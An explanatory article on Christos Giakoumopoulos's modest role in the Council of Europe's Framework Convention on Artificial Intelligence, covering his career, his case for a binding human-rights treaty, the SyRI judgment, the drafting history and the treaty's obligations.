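# Christos Giakoumopoulos and the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence

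## Giakoumopoulos's career and his part in the AI treaty

Christos Giakoumopoulos is a Greek lawyer who was the Council of Europe's Director General of Human Rights and Rule of Law from 1 August 2017 until 1 August 2024. During those seven years the Council of Europe, a 46-state human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, produced the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). The treaty, whose full title also mentions human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is known as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention"). As a framework convention, it sets principles and obligations that bind the states that join it, but lets each state choose how to meet them.

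Government delegates negotiated the Convention. Giakoumopoulos headed the department whose staff supported them, and he argued publicly for regulating AI through human-rights law. The extent of his role in the treaty is not immediately clear because other people did most of the visible work.

### The Council of Europe and the European Union

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is separate from the European Union (EU). All 27 EU members belong to it, as do other states such as the United Kingdom, Turkey, Switzerland and Ukraine. It is easily confused with two EU bodies, the European Council, where EU heads of state and government meet, and the Council of the European Union, where their ministers meet.

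The EU can pass laws that apply directly in every member state, such as its AI Act. The Council of Europe cannot legislate and relies mainly on treaties, which bind only the states that ratify (formally accept) them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, under which individuals can take member states to the court in Strasbourg.

The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, makes the organisation's decisions. The ministers themselves hold a plenary meeting once a year, according to Europe Watchdog. A permanent staff under a Secretary General does the daily work. Giakoumopoulos headed one of its main departments, the Directorate General of Human Rights and Rule of Law.

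### Thirty years in human-rights law

Giakoumopoulos, born in 1958, joined the Council of Europe in 1987. He first worked in the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, which supports the judges, and in the Directorate of Legal Affairs, according to his official Council of Europe biography, *Director General Christos Giakoumopoulos*. From 1994 to 2002 he was Deputy Executive Secretary of the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers that advises states on their constitutions, elections and courts. He then ran the office of Alvaro Gil Robles, the organisation's first Commissioner for Human Rights, until 2004. He next became General Counsel and Director General for Legal and Administrative Affairs at the Council of Europe Development Bank in Paris, which lends for social projects.

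Giakoumopoulos became Director of Monitoring in 2006, a post that involved checking whether states keep their commitments, and Director of Human Rights in 2011. From June 2014 to September 2016 he also advised the Secretary General on Ukraine. In 2017 he became Director General, succeeding Philippe Boillat, who had held the job since 2006.

None of his earlier posts dealt mainly with technology. He came to AI after three decades of work on courts, constitutions and treaty compliance, and it was then only a small part of his responsibilities. The Council of Europe's list of the directorate general's responsibilities includes the prevention of torture, the execution of the Strasbourg court's judgments, bioethics, cybercrime, money laundering, prisons, data protection and integrity in sport. AI appears near the end of the list, next to environmental issues.

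### Who did what in the treaty work

Giakoumopoulos managed the staff who served the people writing the treaty. "Oversight" of the treaty can also mean giving the orders, writing the text, or serving the writers directly, but other people held those roles.

The Committee of Ministers directed the work on the treaty. The Council of Europe's *High Level Segment*, a speech for the opening of the 2022 negotiations, traces that work to the ministers' 2019 session in Helsinki, which approved exploring standards on AI. The Committee of Ministers then set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. According to the Council of Europe's *First meeting of the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, it brought together representatives of the 47 states that were then members; the organisation expelled Russia in 2022. CAHAI's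 successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the treaty. It too worked under terms of reference from the Committee of Ministers, which also made the final decision on adopting the text.

State delegates drafted and negotiated the treaty under chairs they elected from among themselves. CAHAI chose Gregor Strojin, then a state secretary at Slovenia's justice ministry, at its first meeting in November 2019. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2020) records that the delegates re-elected him a year later, at the session where they adopted their feasibility study. When CAI first met, in Rome in April 2022, it elected Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador and vice-director of Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, as chair and Strojin as vice-chair. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) from that meeting also records that the delegates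 asked the chair, not the staff, to prepare a draft text before their next session. Schneider still chaired the committee when it approved the finished draft two years later.

Giakoumopoulos was an international civil servant on the staff side, not one of these delegates, and he did not represent Greece. Sofia Kastranta, a legal counsellor at the Greek foreign ministry, attended the opening meetings of both committees for her government.

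Jan Kleijssen, Director of Information Society and Action against Crime, was the most prominent figure there for most of the period. He and Claudia Luciani, a director in the separate Directorate General of Democracy, jointly chaired CAHAI's first session until the delegates had elected Strojin. Both also welcomed participants to the second session, held online in July 2020. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020), Kleijssen argued there that the pandemic had made the work on AI more important, and he pointed delegates to the organisation's comments on the European Commission's plans for AI. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) shows that he was still opening sessions in January 2023. Hanne Juncher had succeeded him by that September.

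Juncher's remarks give a fair idea of what a director contributed at this stage. In January 2024 she told delegates that the negotiations were a priority for the organisation and needed to finish in March, so that the Committee of Ministers could adopt the treaty in early May, at a meeting for the Council of Europe's 75th anniversary. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on that session places her remarks directly after the chair's. In March she said that agreement on the few provisions still open was well within reach, and wished the committee luck.

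States decided what went into the Convention, but much of their working material came from staff, including the committees' secretaries, who ranked below the directors. Kristian Bartholin was CAI's secretary at the Rome meeting, where the delegates discussed an outline of the future treaty that the secretariat had written. The secretariat later wrote the preliminary text of the explanatory report, the commentary that accompanies the treaty. At the January 2024 session, it also proposed turning the introductory clause of one chapter into a separate provision.

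Giakoumopoulos headed this staff, and two Council of Europe organisation charts make the line of responsibility fairly clear. *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2023), dated 1 September, lists him at the top. Juncher's directorate comes under him and contains Patrick Penninckx's Information Society Department and Bartholin's Digital Development unit. Penninckx, who had been part of CAI's secretariat in Rome, ranked between Juncher and Bartholin. The chart of the same title (2024), dated 1 February, six weeks before CAI approved the text, lists the same four people in the same order, although the directorate and the department had been renamed.

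So he was three levels above the committee's secretary. The directorate general's tasks include advising the Secretary General and the Committee of Ministers on human-rights law and policy, and supporting CAI and seven other committees. His position gave him a say over staff and access to the organisation's leadership, though the committees' reports do not show how he used either. His other duties included serving as acting Executive Secretary of the organisation's anti-torture committee, according to the 2023 chart. His department also shared the AI work with another part of the organisation, since Luciani, who took part in many of the sessions, reported to a different Director General.

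### His appearances before the committees

The clearest record of Giakoumopoulos in the committees' papers is an attendance list. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2019) for CAHAI's first session, held in Strasbourg on 18–20 November 2019, includes him among the organisation's senior officials. The secretariat wrote "apologised" beside the names of two Greek officials who did not come and of several organisations that sent no one, but not beside his, so he probably attended at least part of the meeting.

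What he did there is unknown. The Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019) attributes no remarks to him. Gabriella Battaini-Dragoni, the Deputy Secretary General, gave the opening address, and in closing the chair thanked the French authorities, the secretariat and the Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić.

CAHAI and CAI held sixteen plenary sessions between them up to the approval of the treaty text. Giakoumopoulos is not among the opening speakers in the secretariat's accounts of twelve of these, which cover both committees, and he is absent from the full list of participants for the Rome meeting. On the more ceremonial occasions, someone above him in rank spoke: the Deputy Secretary General in 2019, the Secretary General in December 2020, and a new Deputy Secretary General, Bjørn Berge, in Rome. At working sessions, it was usually someone below him. Kleijssen and Luciani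 gave both the welcome and the closing remarks at CAHAI's last meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021). The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) records that they also joined Schneider in opening CAI's second session that September. Luciani spoke again when CAI met from 31 May to 2 June 2023, this time with Penninckx, a head of department, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023).

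The Council of Europe's list of his speeches is consistent with this. It covers several dozen events from 2017 to 2023, on subjects including the detention of migrants, drug consumption rooms, judicial reform in Turkey and accountability for crimes in Ukraine, but no session of CAHAI or CAI. The entry closest to the treaty work is an online conference of ministers responsible for media and the information society, held on 10–11 June 2021. CAHAI's secretariat had announced it to delegates under the title "Artificial Intelligence, Intelligent Politics".

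This evidence is too thin to show how much influence Giakoumopoulos had. The meeting reports mostly record decisions and formal remarks. A Director General would more likely exert influence through internal instructions, budgets, appointments and conversations with the Secretary General, which the secretariat would not write up in a committee report. He may have mattered a good deal, but nothing in these papers supports calling him the treaty's author or its negotiator. Kleijssen and Juncher led the staff work day to day.

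### From CAHAI's creation to signature

Giakoumopoulos left before the treaty's signing ceremony. His successor, Gianluca Esposito, had been running the private office of the Secretary General and the Deputy Secretary General. According to the Council of Europe's *Director General Gianluca Esposito*, he joined the organisation in 1995 and worked on several of its conventions, including ones on corruption, cybercrime and human trafficking. It also lists six years as a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund.

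Most of the dates below come from the committees' own papers. The date of the June 2022 mandate comes from EU Monitor, and the dates of the treaty's adoption and opening for signature come from Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

- **11 September 2019:** The Committee of Ministers adopts CAHAI's terms of reference.
- **18–20 November 2019:** CAHAI meets for the first time and elects Strojin as chair; Giakoumopoulos is on the list of participants.
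- **15–17 December 2020:** CAHAI unanimously adopts its feasibility study.
- **30 November–2 December 2021:** CAHAI holds its last meeting and adopts a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework.
- **4–6 April 2022:** CAI meets for the first time, elects Schneider as chair and unanimously recommends a binding treaty that non-member states can also join.
- **30 June 2022:** The Committee of Ministers instructs CAI to "proceed speedily" with a convention.
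- **11–14 March 2024:** CAI approves the draft at its tenth session and has the secretariat send it to the Committee of Ministers, as the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on that session records.
- **17 May 2024:** The Committee of Ministers adopts the Convention.
- **1 August 2024:** Esposito succeeds Giakoumopoulos, who thus leaves office after the adoption and before the first signatures.
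- **5 September 2024:** The Convention opens for signature.

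## His argument for a binding human-rights treaty on AI

Giakoumopoulos made his fullest known case for the Convention in Paris on 11 March 2024, the day delegates in Strasbourg began their last negotiating session. It takes up four sentences of a speech mostly about other subjects. His other recorded remarks on AI are also brief, and he does not answer critics in any of them. Testing his argument therefore means supplying objections and replies that he did not discuss.

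### What a human-rights approach is

A human-rights approach to AI judges a system by its effects on rights that people can enforce. It needs a person who holds the right, a state with a duty to respect and protect it, and a court or similar body that can provide a remedy. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, judges dealing with privacy, free expression and several other rights ask the same standard questions whether a case involves a paper file or a machine-learning model. They ask whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law allowed it to, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society, which largely means proportionate to that aim.

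Giakoumopoulos valued this concreteness. In a speech in Moscow, published in the Council of Europe's *European Convention on Human Rights at 70* (2020), he said that the Strasbourg system deals with "concrete human rights complaints" instead of abstract grievances and aims to give victims redress. He credited the focus on individual legal claims with taking the politics out of some controversial issues. A few years later, writing in a personal capacity in *Human rights in Europe in the 21st century*, he argued that human rights risk losing their binding force and becoming "mere political demands" when people treat them as moral ideas that each person may interpret.

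Giakoumopoulos argues for a binding treaty rather than voluntary ethics codes. A code can contain the same words as a treaty, such as fairness, transparency and human dignity, but a company that breaks its own code usually answers to nobody outside the company.

Product-safety and market rules bind companies by setting requirements that a product must meet before anyone can sell or use it. An authority can fine the seller or order the product off the market. But the main legal relationship is between the regulator and the company, and a person the product harms may have no claim under those rules.

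Technical work on keeping advanced AI under control deals instead with whether a system does what its operators intend, and whether they can correct it or switch it off. But a fraud-detection program might follow its operators' instructions perfectly and still violate the rights of the people it flags.

### From guidance to a treaty

AI was a minor theme in his speeches at first. In December 2019, a month after CAHAI's first session, Giakoumopoulos (2019), in *Speech by Christos Giakoumopoulos*, told the management board of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) that AI was a priority for the Council of Europe. He gave it one sentence, which also covered human trafficking for labour exploitation. A year later he addressed the same board and, according to the text in the Council of Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) 35th Management Board* (2020), mentioned AI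 only in a list of topics for 2021. In his Moscow speech on the challenges facing the European Convention on Human Rights, he did not include AI among them.

In his closing remarks to the media ministers' online conference in June 2021, Giakoumopoulos said that new platforms and devices had not always lived up to expectations on human rights (*Closing remarks by Christos Giakoumopoulos*, 2021). He promised that the Council of Europe would "continue to provide guidance on the use of technologies, including artificial intelligence", and said that standards derived from the European Convention on Human Rights should shape it. He did not call for a treaty or any other new binding law on AI.

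The ministers were a little bolder in the Council of Europe's *Final Declaration* (2021). They committed themselves to creating legal frameworks to protect free expression when platforms moderate content, and to tackling online election campaigning. They added that this might include "international and national legally binding regulation where appropriate". So they were already willing to consider binding rules, at least for online media.

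By December 2021 he was mentioning binding law as an option, but he expressed no preference for it over non-binding instruments. Giakoumopoulos (2021), in *Annual speech by Christos Giakoumopoulos*, told FRA's board that two weeks earlier CAHAI had adopted its paper on the elements of a legal framework, which covered both kinds of instrument. He said "possible negotiations" would begin the next year under CAI. Elsewhere in the speech he was less reserved about treaties. Turkey had just left the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, and he said the treaty provided standards, monitoring and international co-operation "that no country alone can replicate". He later made much the same argument for an AI treaty.

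Giakoumopoulos emphasised guidance in June 2021, a choice of instruments that December, and a binding treaty in March 2024. His public position followed the organisation's at each stage, and the timing suggests that this explains the shift more simply than a change of mind would. In 2021 the Committee of Ministers had not yet decided to have a treaty, and a senior official who publicly demanded one would have pre-empted the governments he served. At their Reykjavik summit in May 2023, the heads of state and government made finishing the Convention a priority. His private preference in 2021 is unknown.

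### The argument in Paris

His audience in Paris was the general assembly of the IERDJ, a French institute for research on law and justice. Most of the speech was about carrying out the Strasbourg court's judgments, the EU's plan to join the European Convention on Human Rights, the environment and Ukraine. On AI, Giakoumopoulos (2024), in *Assemblée Générale de l’IERDJ*, first granted that the benefits of digital technology were clear. He then argued, in French, as follows:

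1. The recommendations on AI from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, and from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, were key steps in raising awareness and in regulating the most delicate aspects of AI worldwide.
2. Ethical norms and market regulation will not be enough, on their own, to protect people against abuse and misuse.
3. Purely national laws, or even regional ones, risk fragmenting the protection of fundamental human rights.
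4. Hence the importance of a legally binding framework of global reach.

He did not name the EU's AI Act, but he probably had it in mind. The Act is a market regulation and a regional law, and the European Parliament approved it two days later.

Both premises are carefully worded: ethical norms are insufficient "on their own", and regional laws only "risk" fragmentation. This makes the premises easy to defend but limits what they can support. They show that a binding global treaty could be a useful addition to other rules, but not that it is the best use of governments' effort or that any particular treaty would be strong enough to help.

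### Ethical norms and market rules

The case for voluntary norms is stronger than the second premise implies. All 193 of UNESCO's then member states adopted its recommendation in November 2021. By contrast, Giakoumopoulos's own list of participants in the treaty negotiations included the Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and eleven other states, but no African country, China or India. Voluntary texts are also easier to update. The OECD adopted its recommendation in 2019 and revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The treaty's negotiators then used the new definition almost word for word.

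Treaties are slow, and Giakoumopoulos's Paris speech contains two examples. He mentioned a 1998 Council of Europe convention on environmental crime that had never entered into force. He also said that ratification can take some time, referring to the EU's accession to the European Convention on Human Rights, an idea more than forty years old. A voluntary norm that governments apply now may protect more people than a treaty they never ratify.

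His best reply is that wide support and quick revision do not give anybody a remedy. If a government ignores UNESCO's recommendation, the person it harms generally cannot sue on that basis. In his personal article, Giakoumopoulos made a related complaint that internet platforms' self-regulation often follows their financial interests and leaves the state "in the role of an abashed observer". He welcomed the two recommendations, so he did not have to choose between them and a treaty. But his reply is sound only if the treaty itself gives people something they can enforce, and a binding text with vague duties might not.

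The case against relying on market regulation is harder to make, because the AI Act does more than regulate the market. It bans some practices, including certain forms of social scoring. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use many high-risk systems. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on such systems. An EU citizen could fairly question the need for a second layer of rights protection.

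One reason for a treaty alongside the EU's AI Act is that 19 of the Council of Europe's 46 members are outside the EU. Another is that the Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority but creates no right to compensation. There is also some evidence that the Act's duties to assess risks to fundamental rights are hard to carry out. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 38 suppliers, users and experts in five EU countries about AI in sensitive areas such as asylum, employment and law enforcement. Its December 2025 report describes the difficulties of assessing these risks, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. This does not help the case for a treaty much, though, because an organisation that struggles to assess the risks under the AI Act will struggle under a treaty too.

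### Fragmentation

Giakoumopoulos did not explain in Paris why fragmentation is harmful. Presumably he meant that people's protection against the same AI system would depend on where they lived, and that developers could work wherever the rules were weakest. Both are reasonable worries about software that companies sell in dozens of countries.

The difficulty is that a framework convention lets each state choose its own measures. After ratifying, one state can pass a detailed statute while another points to laws it already has. The broad participation he praised makes such differences more likely, because a text that many governments can accept tends to be general. According to Digital Watch, Mario Hernández Ramos said when presenting the Convention at a session in 2025 that detailed regulation had been hard to reconcile with consensus among so many countries, and that the outcome was general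 principles and minimal obligations for the private sector.

A defender of the treaty could say that it sets minimum standards above which states may differ, as they do under the European Convention on Human Rights. In his Moscow speech, Giakoumopoulos noted that the Strasbourg court leaves governments some room for judgement but is strictest about the essence of fundamental rights. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty is a precedent for minimum standards that extend beyond Europe. Uruguay, Mexico and Senegal are among the non-European countries that have joined the original treaty of 1981. In June 2018 Giakoumopoulos gave the welcome address at a conference on the updated version of the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2018) described as the only binding international treaty in its field.

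The comparison with the European Convention on Human Rights is weaker than it looks, because that treaty has a court to decide when a state has fallen below the minimum standard and the AI treaty does not. In March 2024, during discussions of later versions of the Council of Europe's environmental law, Giakoumopoulos compared two ways of protecting the right to a healthy environment. He said a stand-alone convention could more easily deal with matters such as companies' responsibility for damage. But it would lack the essential advantage of a protocol to the European Convention, which is that individuals could take a case to Strasbourg and obtain a binding judgment. He did not apply the comparison to AI, but the AI treaty is also a stand-alone convention and has the same weakness, which is serious for an argument that began from enforceable rights.

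### The law that already applies

Perhaps Europe did not need a new treaty, because the European Convention on Human Rights already covers governments' use of AI. Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, held that existing law must apply. In *Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights calls for human rights…* (2019), she also reported that non-governmental organisations had alerted her to problems with automated decisions on social benefits. A Dutch court considered such a system a year later.

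SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (system risk indication), was a Dutch government tool for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. Under legislation in force since 2014, public bodies could ask the social affairs ministry to combine their records on the residents of an area. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, debts and benefits. An agency replaced names with codes and ran the records against a risk model. Officials then examined the matches and could issue a "risk report" marking a person as worth investigating. The government did not tell people about the reports on them, and it kept the risk model secret.

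Civil-society groups and a trade union federation sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into private life. The system was not transparent or verifiable enough, because without access to the model and its indicators, neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, since the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem neighbourhoods. The court declared that the relevant provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

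The SyRI case strongly supports Giakoumopoulos's view that human-rights rules on AI should be binding. A voluntary code would not have stopped SyRI, and neither would the Dutch constitution, which bars courts from reviewing whether acts of parliament are constitutional. But the constitution also requires courts to set aside legislation that conflicts with treaty provisions binding on everyone, and the claimants won because they could rely on a binding human-rights treaty. That treaty dates from 1950 and does not mention algorithms, so the need for a second one is less obvious.

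If the Convention had been in force for the Netherlands at the time, it would probably have helped most before the lawsuit. It requires states to have measures for assessing risks to human rights, documenting systems that could significantly affect those rights, and giving the people affected enough information to contest decisions. Proper measures might have exposed SyRI's problems before the government used it on anyone. The lawsuit came years after the legislation and depended on organisations with the money and patience to bring it.

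The Convention might have added little in court. It applies to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The claimants suspected that SyRI used self-learning methods, the state denied it, and the court could not tell who was right. The parties might therefore have spent months arguing over whether the treaty applied, a problem that Article 8 did not raise. A Dutch court might also have found the Convention's duties too general to override a statute, because they leave so much to each government.

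There are therefore two better replies to the objection about existing law. The first is practical: a treaty can turn broad rights into more specific duties, although non-binding guidance could do some of this too. FRA's *Now is the time to ensure artificial intelligence works for Europeans* (2020) reported confusion about AI's impact on people's rights, even among organisations already using it, and called on policymakers to give more guidance on how existing rules apply. CAHAI's feasibility study also found gaps in the law. The second is that the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the United States, Canada or Japan, all of which took part in the negotiations. For people there, a new treaty could add an international obligation that the Convention does not provide. The SyRI case does not weaken this part of Giakoumopoulos's argument, but it depends entirely on such countries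 joining.

### The risks he names

In his remarks on AI, Giakoumopoulos warned mostly of dangers to public life. In the personal article, which he probably wrote in late 2023 or early 2024, he said that new technologies including AI were "changing our perception of reality and reshaping the realm of public debate". Referring readers to the Secretary General, he added that AI was altering the information people receive, and so the choices they make, and that it would play a fundamental role in public institutions and in how citizens take part in democracy. In Paris he spoke more generally of abuse, misuse and negative consequences for human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

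He gave few examples when he spoke about AI. He did not mention biased data or wrongful benefit decisions, which were by then standard topics in discussions of AI and human rights, or the SyRI judgment. This is a little surprising for a lawyer who thought the strength of human-rights law lay in concrete complaints.

He never addressed loss of control over advanced AI, where a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. He came closest in Paris, when he described a note on generative AI by the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. The note concerns a different problem, professionals relying too heavily on software. It advises judges and other court staff to stay in charge of their own decisions and to look critically at what tools such as ChatGPT propose. He used the phrase "existential threat" in the same speech,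 but about Russia's war against Ukraine.

The subject was already fairly well known by then. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control" in advanced AI. His phrase "abuse and misuse" instead suggests harm by people using systems that work as intended.

Human-rights law could cover some of this. The Strasbourg court has held that the right to life obliges governments to protect people from dangerous activities they know about, as in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), where a methane explosion at a rubbish tip had killed 39 people. A lawyer could try to extend that duty to the development of dangerous AI, and Giakoumopoulos, who began his career in that court's registry, would have known the case law. However, the judgment came eleven years after the explosion. Courts can award compensation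 and order changes after a disaster of that size, but these remedies would be of little use if the harm were irreversible and much larger.

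## How the treaty was prepared and whom it binds

Governments chose a framework convention over a more detailed treaty, and they let each state decide how to deal with private companies. These two decisions largely determined how much the Convention could do. Both made the treaty easier to join but its duties less precise.

### The gaps in existing law

CAHAI adopted its feasibility study in December 2020, at an online session with more than 200 participants (Council of Europe, *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*, 2020). The study accepts that there was "no legal vacuum", since human-rights treaties, data-protection law and other rules already applied to AI, but it identifies several gaps (Council of Europe, *Feasibility Study*, 2020).

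One gap is that existing rights are very general. The right to a fair trial does not mention AI, so a judge must decide whether it lets defendants examine an AI system that produced evidence against them, and judges in different countries may disagree. CAHAI suggested spelling out this right, along with a duty on developers to look for and reduce unjust bias. It also found that the law did not explicitly guarantee human oversight, technical robustness or explanations of AI decisions. People who cannot find out how a system reached a decision will struggle to show that it discriminated against them.

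Someone whose privacy an AI system violates can go to court, but damage to an election may have no obvious individual victim who could sue. CAHAI concluded that public authorities would need to oversee systems that risked causing this second kind of harm. It also worried about the lack of common rules for AI products that cross borders.

Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) put the case more strongly in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, which explains the study to the general public. They wrote that current rules were inadequate and that "a new legal framework is needed".

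### Choosing the instrument

The study's drafters disagreed about whether it should favour binding law. According to the Council of Europe's record of a drafting meeting, some wanted to present all the options neutrally, while others said a mere list would give CAHAI no clear guidance.

The option with the strongest enforcement was a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. It could have established new rights without waiting for a suitable case to reach the Strasbourg court. But CAHAI thought a protocol was unsuitable for detailed requirements, and pointed out that it would bind only the states that ratified it. The court was overloaded and might lack the technical knowledge for AI cases. A protocol also could not have bound the United States or Japan, which cannot join the European Convention.

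CAHAI also considered amending existing treaties, such as those on data protection and cybercrime. National data-protection authorities could then have supervised AI as well. But each treaty covers only part of the subject, and states had updated the data-protection treaty as recently as 2018. Non-binding texts would be quick to adopt, but CAHAI considered them insufficient on their own. Giakoumopoulos took the same view in Paris just over three years later.

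The study favoured a mixture of binding and non-binding texts, with either a convention or a framework convention at the centre. A year later CAHAI went further and, in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), recommended a "legally binding transversal instrument", meaning a treaty that applies across all sectors. CAHAI wanted states outside Europe to be able to join, and it leaned towards giving individuals some direct rights as well as placing duties on governments.

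### What a framework convention gains and gives up

An ordinary convention typically creates specific rights and obligations. The feasibility study warned that ratifying a framework convention would not by itself let people invoke rights under it, because each state would first need to pass further legislation.

The study gave three reasons for accepting this loss of precision. Detailed rules might be premature for a fast-changing technology, discourage governments from joining, and hold back useful research. States could also add detailed protocols later, as they did with the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which now has a protocol against human cloning. But each protocol needs its own ratifications, so states that postpone the detail may never agree on it.

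CAHAI cited the data-protection treaty of 1981, with 55 parties, and the cybercrime convention of 2001, with 66, as treaties with global reach. Both are ordinary conventions with fairly specific rules, so they do not show that general wording attracts more states. The idea is still plausible. The two treaties had had forty and twenty years to gather those parties, and a looser text might do so faster.

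### The negotiations

In his Paris speech, Giakoumopoulos said that the parties to the negotiations were the 46 member states, the EU and eleven other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. He said other international organisations and about 70 non-governmental organisations and private-sector representatives were also involved.

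These outside bodies had less access than his list might suggest. Campaigners had helped to write the feasibility study. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital-rights group, reported that its co-founder Eleftherios Chelioudakis had worked on it for four months. When CAI negotiated the treaty, outside groups could comment on drafts, but the drafting group worked confidentially. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had got non-governmental organisations excluded from the drafting.

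CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended the secrecy in February 2023 after a series of leaks. He said delegates needed to be able to take positions without being quoted in public. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), a legal analysis of the treaty, points out that such secrecy was normal for the organisation. In the 1960s the Committee of Ministers refused to publish the preparatory papers for its treaties and agreed to issue explanatory reports instead.

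The available drafts show what changed, though not who wanted the changes. The table compares CAHAI's recommendations with the first draft and the treaty.

| Subject | CAHAI, December 2021 | First draft, June 2022 | Treaty, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same scope as public bodies | Direct coverage | Each state chooses how to address the risks |
| Individual rights | Some direct rights, plus duties on states | Rights to see records and to human review, among others | Duties on states; no new human rights |
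| Risk levels | Categories such as low, high and unacceptable | Significant and unacceptable | No fixed categories |
| Bans | Possible where no other measure would work | Bans on some systems | Each state assesses whether certain uses need one |
| AI in the public sector | Human review of decisions, with exceptions | Legal basis and a prior check of necessity and proportionality | General duty to protect human rights |

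A revised draft of January 2023 dropped the risk levels. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies, most of the specific rights, and the requirements of legality, necessity and proportionality for public-sector AI. The Dutch court asked similar questions about SyRI. European governments still have to meet these requirements under the European Convention on Human Rights, so their omission matters most for states outside Europe.

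### What the Convention requires

Most of the obligations in the text that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted begin with the words "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". A state whose laws are already adequate can therefore keep them as they are. The main duties are as follows:

- **Human rights and democracy:** States must ensure that AI activities are consistent with their existing human-rights obligations. They must also seek to protect democratic processes, judicial independence and people's access to public debate.
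- **Principles:** Their measures must cover human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and the reliability of AI systems.
- **Remedies:** People must have accessible and effective remedies when AI leads to violations of their human rights. They need enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain to the authorities.
- **Notification:** States must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a human, "as appropriate for the context".
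- **Supervision:** Each state must have an independent mechanism to oversee compliance. It must also report to a conference of the treaty's parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

States must also have measures for managing the risks of AI.

The wording often limits these duties. States must provide remedies only to the extent that their international obligations already require them. The duty to document AI systems applies only to those that could "significantly affect human rights", and the treaty does not specify who decides what is significant. Stoyanova objects that human-rights law normally requires a remedy for minor interferences too.

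The explanatory report says that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights or human-rights obligations. Stoyanova concludes that the treaty therefore does little to fill the first gap identified in the feasibility study, the lack of specific rules. A defendant facing AI-generated evidence gains little from the treaty, because it relies on other law to define the right to a fair trial.

Stoyanova is more hopeful about the principles. The Strasbourg court often uses other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so it could use this one to develop the law on AI. That would give the principles some of the force the treaty lacks, but it would help only people who can bring cases to Strasbourg. When Stoyanova was writing, the court had not yet ruled on harm caused by an AI system. Its closest cases concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition.

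### Private companies under Article 3

Article 3 requires every state that joins to apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The Convention therefore covers a city that uses AI to assess benefit claims and a company that does so for the city under contract.

States have a looser duty for other private actors, such as a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. States must "address risks and impacts" from these actors' AI activities in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. A state can either apply the treaty's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can change it at any time.

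So a state cannot ignore private companies. But the explanatory report says that appropriate measures need not include new legislation and may be administrative or voluntary. A government could therefore rely partly on companies' own codes of conduct, although Giakoumopoulos had argued that ethical norms alone would not protect people.

Treaties normally apply to companies through national law, so even under the first draft, governments would have had to impose the rules on companies. The final text gives governments more freedom to decide what those rules are.

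Three parties have declared their choice. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page on a Dutch government site, lists 21 signatories and these declarations:

- **Norway**, on signing in September 2024, said that it would apply the treaty's obligations to private actors.
- **Ukraine**, on signing in May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures" and did not say what they would be.
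- **The EU**, on ratifying in May 2026, said that it would apply the obligations through its AI Act to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

The other signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, can still declare their choice when they ratify.

The EU chose what looks like the stricter option, but this may change little for companies, which must obey the AI Act anyway. Ukraine could in principle protect people just as well by passing a strong law of its own. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, and the declarations support her view. The periodic reports should be more informative than the declarations, because states must use them to describe what they have done about both public and private uses of AI.

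### Security, defence and research

The Convention does not cover national defence. CAHAI had expected this, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from its work.

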